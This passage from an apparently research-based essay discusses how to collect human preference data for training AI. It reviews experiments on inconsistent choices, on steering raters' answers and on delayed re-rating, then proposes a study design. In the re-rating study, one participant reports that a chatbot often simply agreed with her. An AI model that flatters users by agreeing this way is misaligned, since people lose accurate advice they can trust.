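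The share of possible inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4% overall, but it stayed at about 14% for questions that tested whether turning down a safe option should affect a person's later choices. Students faced the same pressure on these questions as on the others, so they were probably not just trying to please the researchers. Across the experiment, the estimated random error in their choices fell by about 70%, while their average willingness to take risks showed no clear change. Reflection might similarly settle many individual decisions about giving while leaving the overall rate of giving almost unchanged.

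In an experiment with real money, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*) first asked 110 participants which rules they wanted to follow. Participants could let a rule choose for them or choose themselves. One rule was that someone who picks A over B and B over C should get A over C. The researchers also offered each rule's opposite, such as giving that person C over A. About 85% of participants wanted the sensible rules, and about 10% wanted the opposites. Participants then chose between lotteries, and the researchers showed them every case in which their choices broke a rule they had adopted.

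| Response to the conflict | Sensible rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Dropped the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict alone | 37% | 33% |
| Other changes | 3% | 11% |

The right-hand column roughly indicates how much pressure or confusion affected people's choices. In a fifth of cases, people changed their choices to fit a rule that they had almost no reason to follow. People who adopt such rules may be unusually compliant, but the gap was similar among those who had adopted both a rule and its opposite (40% against 19%). Pressure therefore seems to explain some of the laboratory revisions, but probably not most of them.

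The results were less encouraging online, where developers are more likely to recruit. Nielsen and Rehbeck ran a shorter version with 500 people and a more complicated rule about mixing two lotteries with a third. People changed their choices to fit the rule in 31% of conflicts, and to fit its opposite in 31% as well. Those who did badly on puzzles like the bat-and-ball problem were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule. Those who did well were about equally likely to do either. Perhaps some people defer to a rule when they don't trust their own judgment, although Nielsen and Rehbeck don't draw firm conclusions from this.

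*Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. For just two of the six rules, people revised their choices reliably more often for the sensible version than for its opposite. Bayle and colleagues then tested one of those two rules on 451 new people online. Under this rule, adding a third option shouldn't reverse a person's choice between the first two. Participants who had broken the rule corrected 21% of their violations on average, compared with 7% for its opposite. The laboratory figures, by the same measure, were 71% and 17%. So the effect is real for this rule, but most people who saw their contradictions online did not fix them.

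The rule closest to the problem of the 25 switchers is that someone who picks A over B once should always pick A over B. In the laboratory, people resolved 79% of their conflicts with this rule by changing a choice. Bayle and colleagues found no reliable difference between this rule and its opposite, but the laboratory data contain only seven conflicts with the opposite rule, so their test had little chance of detecting a difference.

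If 79% of the switchers settled their conflicts, about 20 would give a final answer and five would not. The share of givers among people with a settled answer could then be anywhere from 63%, if all 20 chose keeping, to 84%, if all 20 chose giving. The lottery experiments can't narrow this range, because a lottery affects nobody else. Someone who sees that she gave and then kept may feel pressure to look generous as well as consistent, and the two pressures are hard to separate. She should at least decide in private, with real money at stake. It would also be better not to label the answers "quick" and "considered", since people rate deliberation more highly even when it is no more accurate.

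### Training people to answer in a particular way

A developer could also try to prevent conflicts by influencing how people answer. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple delivery game. A vehicle lost a point for each move, and gained one for each coin and 50 for reaching its destination. Participants learned the scoring and compared pairs of short routes. They could judge a route by the points it had collected so far, or by how close its decisions came to the best possible ones. The two standards can conflict, for example when one vehicle stops for coins and the other heads straight for its destination.

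The researchers tried three ways of steering people towards either standard. Showing the relevant number beside each route worked for both standards, and so did training people to calculate it. Changing only the question had a smaller effect. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" reliably moved people towards counting points, but asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no reliable effect. The training and new-question groups had only nine or ten people each.

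After training on a standard in one game, people who judged routes in another carried over the habit of counting points but not the harder habit of judging decisions. They also reported more difficulty concentrating when they had learned the harder standard. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that training people's quick intuition might work better than having them calculate. People who follow instructions don't always produce better data. Training people to count points made their answers fit that standard, but reward models trained on those answers performed worse.

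The researchers could check all this because they had set the vehicle's goals themselves, but no one can set a player's concern for others that way. If a developer trained the 25 switchers to consider the group's total, they might all give at both speeds, and the conflicts would disappear from the data. The developer couldn't tell whether the training had helped the switchers express their values or replaced those values with the developer's.

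People may also adjust their answers without any training. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and co-workers in which people who believed their responses would shape an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it better norms. A player who knows that an AI will learn from her might give away her $4 partly to show it how to behave, even though the money is real.

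Researchers can also interpret people's choices differently without changing how people make them. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, treat a rater's pick as a judgment about how far each answer falls short of what the model could have done. This improved results on mathematical problems and on human preference data, but it gives no reason to trust one of two contradictory picks over the other.

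### Asking again after the consequences

People sometimes learn things after a decision that they couldn't have worked out beforehand. The browser extension by Gebreegziabher and colleagues, described earlier, includes a second round of ratings meant to capture this, on average 44 hours after the first. Of the 40 trust ratings that changed, 32 went down. Relevance ratings changed more often but less consistently, with 36 going down and 18 going up. One participant had relied on a chatbot's answer when confidently telling colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned that the policy no longer existed.

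The study's weaknesses include a tiny sample and recorded conversations that were mostly about homework. The drop in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), but it was the only significant result among five kinds of rating, so it could easily be a fluke. The extension sends its second request when a related email arrives, but the email doesn't prove that the person acted on the AI's advice. Being asked repeatedly may itself change people's views. One participant said the surveys had made her more aware of how often the chatbot simply agreed with her.

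A second answer would be harder to interpret for cooperation, because the consequences of a gift depend on other people. A player who gives her $4 may be glad if the other three do the same and sorry if they all keep their money, although she made the same decision with the same information. Her regret would then reflect how her group behaved more than how much she cares about others. A developer could partly correct for this by asking her twice after the game, before and after she learns what the others did. Regret before she knows the result is better evidence that she thinks the gift was a mistake.

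### A design for collecting the data

To compare these rules on real people, a developer needs better data than two answers from each person. The following design would provide that data at a reasonable cost.

Participants learn the rules of a public goods game and take a comprehension test before the program assigns any time limits, so time pressure can't affect the test results. The main analysis includes all participants, even those who fail the test.

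Each question uses the same game with a different payoff for contributing, and participants see that payoff only when the clock starts. This way they can't decide while reading the instructions, and they have very little to read once the clock is running. The program sets a random time limit, such as a deadline of between 3 and 10 seconds or an enforced wait of between 10 and 40 seconds. Varying the limit lets the developer see roughly when answers begin to change.

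Participants make choices with real money at both speeds, and at both speeds they also say what someone in their position ought to do. Each person's answers about the same game then fill all four cells of the table in the first section. Three payoffs, two speeds and two kinds of answer make 12 questions. Asking each one twice makes 24, which the developer can spread in random order over two sessions a week apart, so that it is harder for people to repeat an earlier answer from memory.

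The repeated questions show how often people change their answers even when the speed stays the same. Suppose 25% of answers differ between a fast and a slow version of a question, and 15% differ between two fast versions. Then more than half of the apparent conflicts would probably have occurred without any change of speed.

The program records how long each answer takes and accepts late ones. A small payment for answering within the time limit should get most people to do so, as it did in the first study by Isler and colleagues. Late answers stay in the group the program assigned, to avoid the selection problem described earlier.

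After the second session, participants see some of their own answers in pairs, including pairs that match, without being told which answer was fast. They can change either answer, both or neither. The developer then pays out one random choice. It asks participants whether they would choose the same way again, once before revealing what the others did and once after.

Asking the same people at both speeds also requires fewer participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap like the one between 75% and 70%, a developer would need about 2,500 people split into two groups. If each person answers at both speeds and a quarter of them change their answer, as in the example, the developer would need only about 780. The developer should store every answer with its response time, time limit and payoff, so that anyone who prefers a different rule can apply it to the same data.
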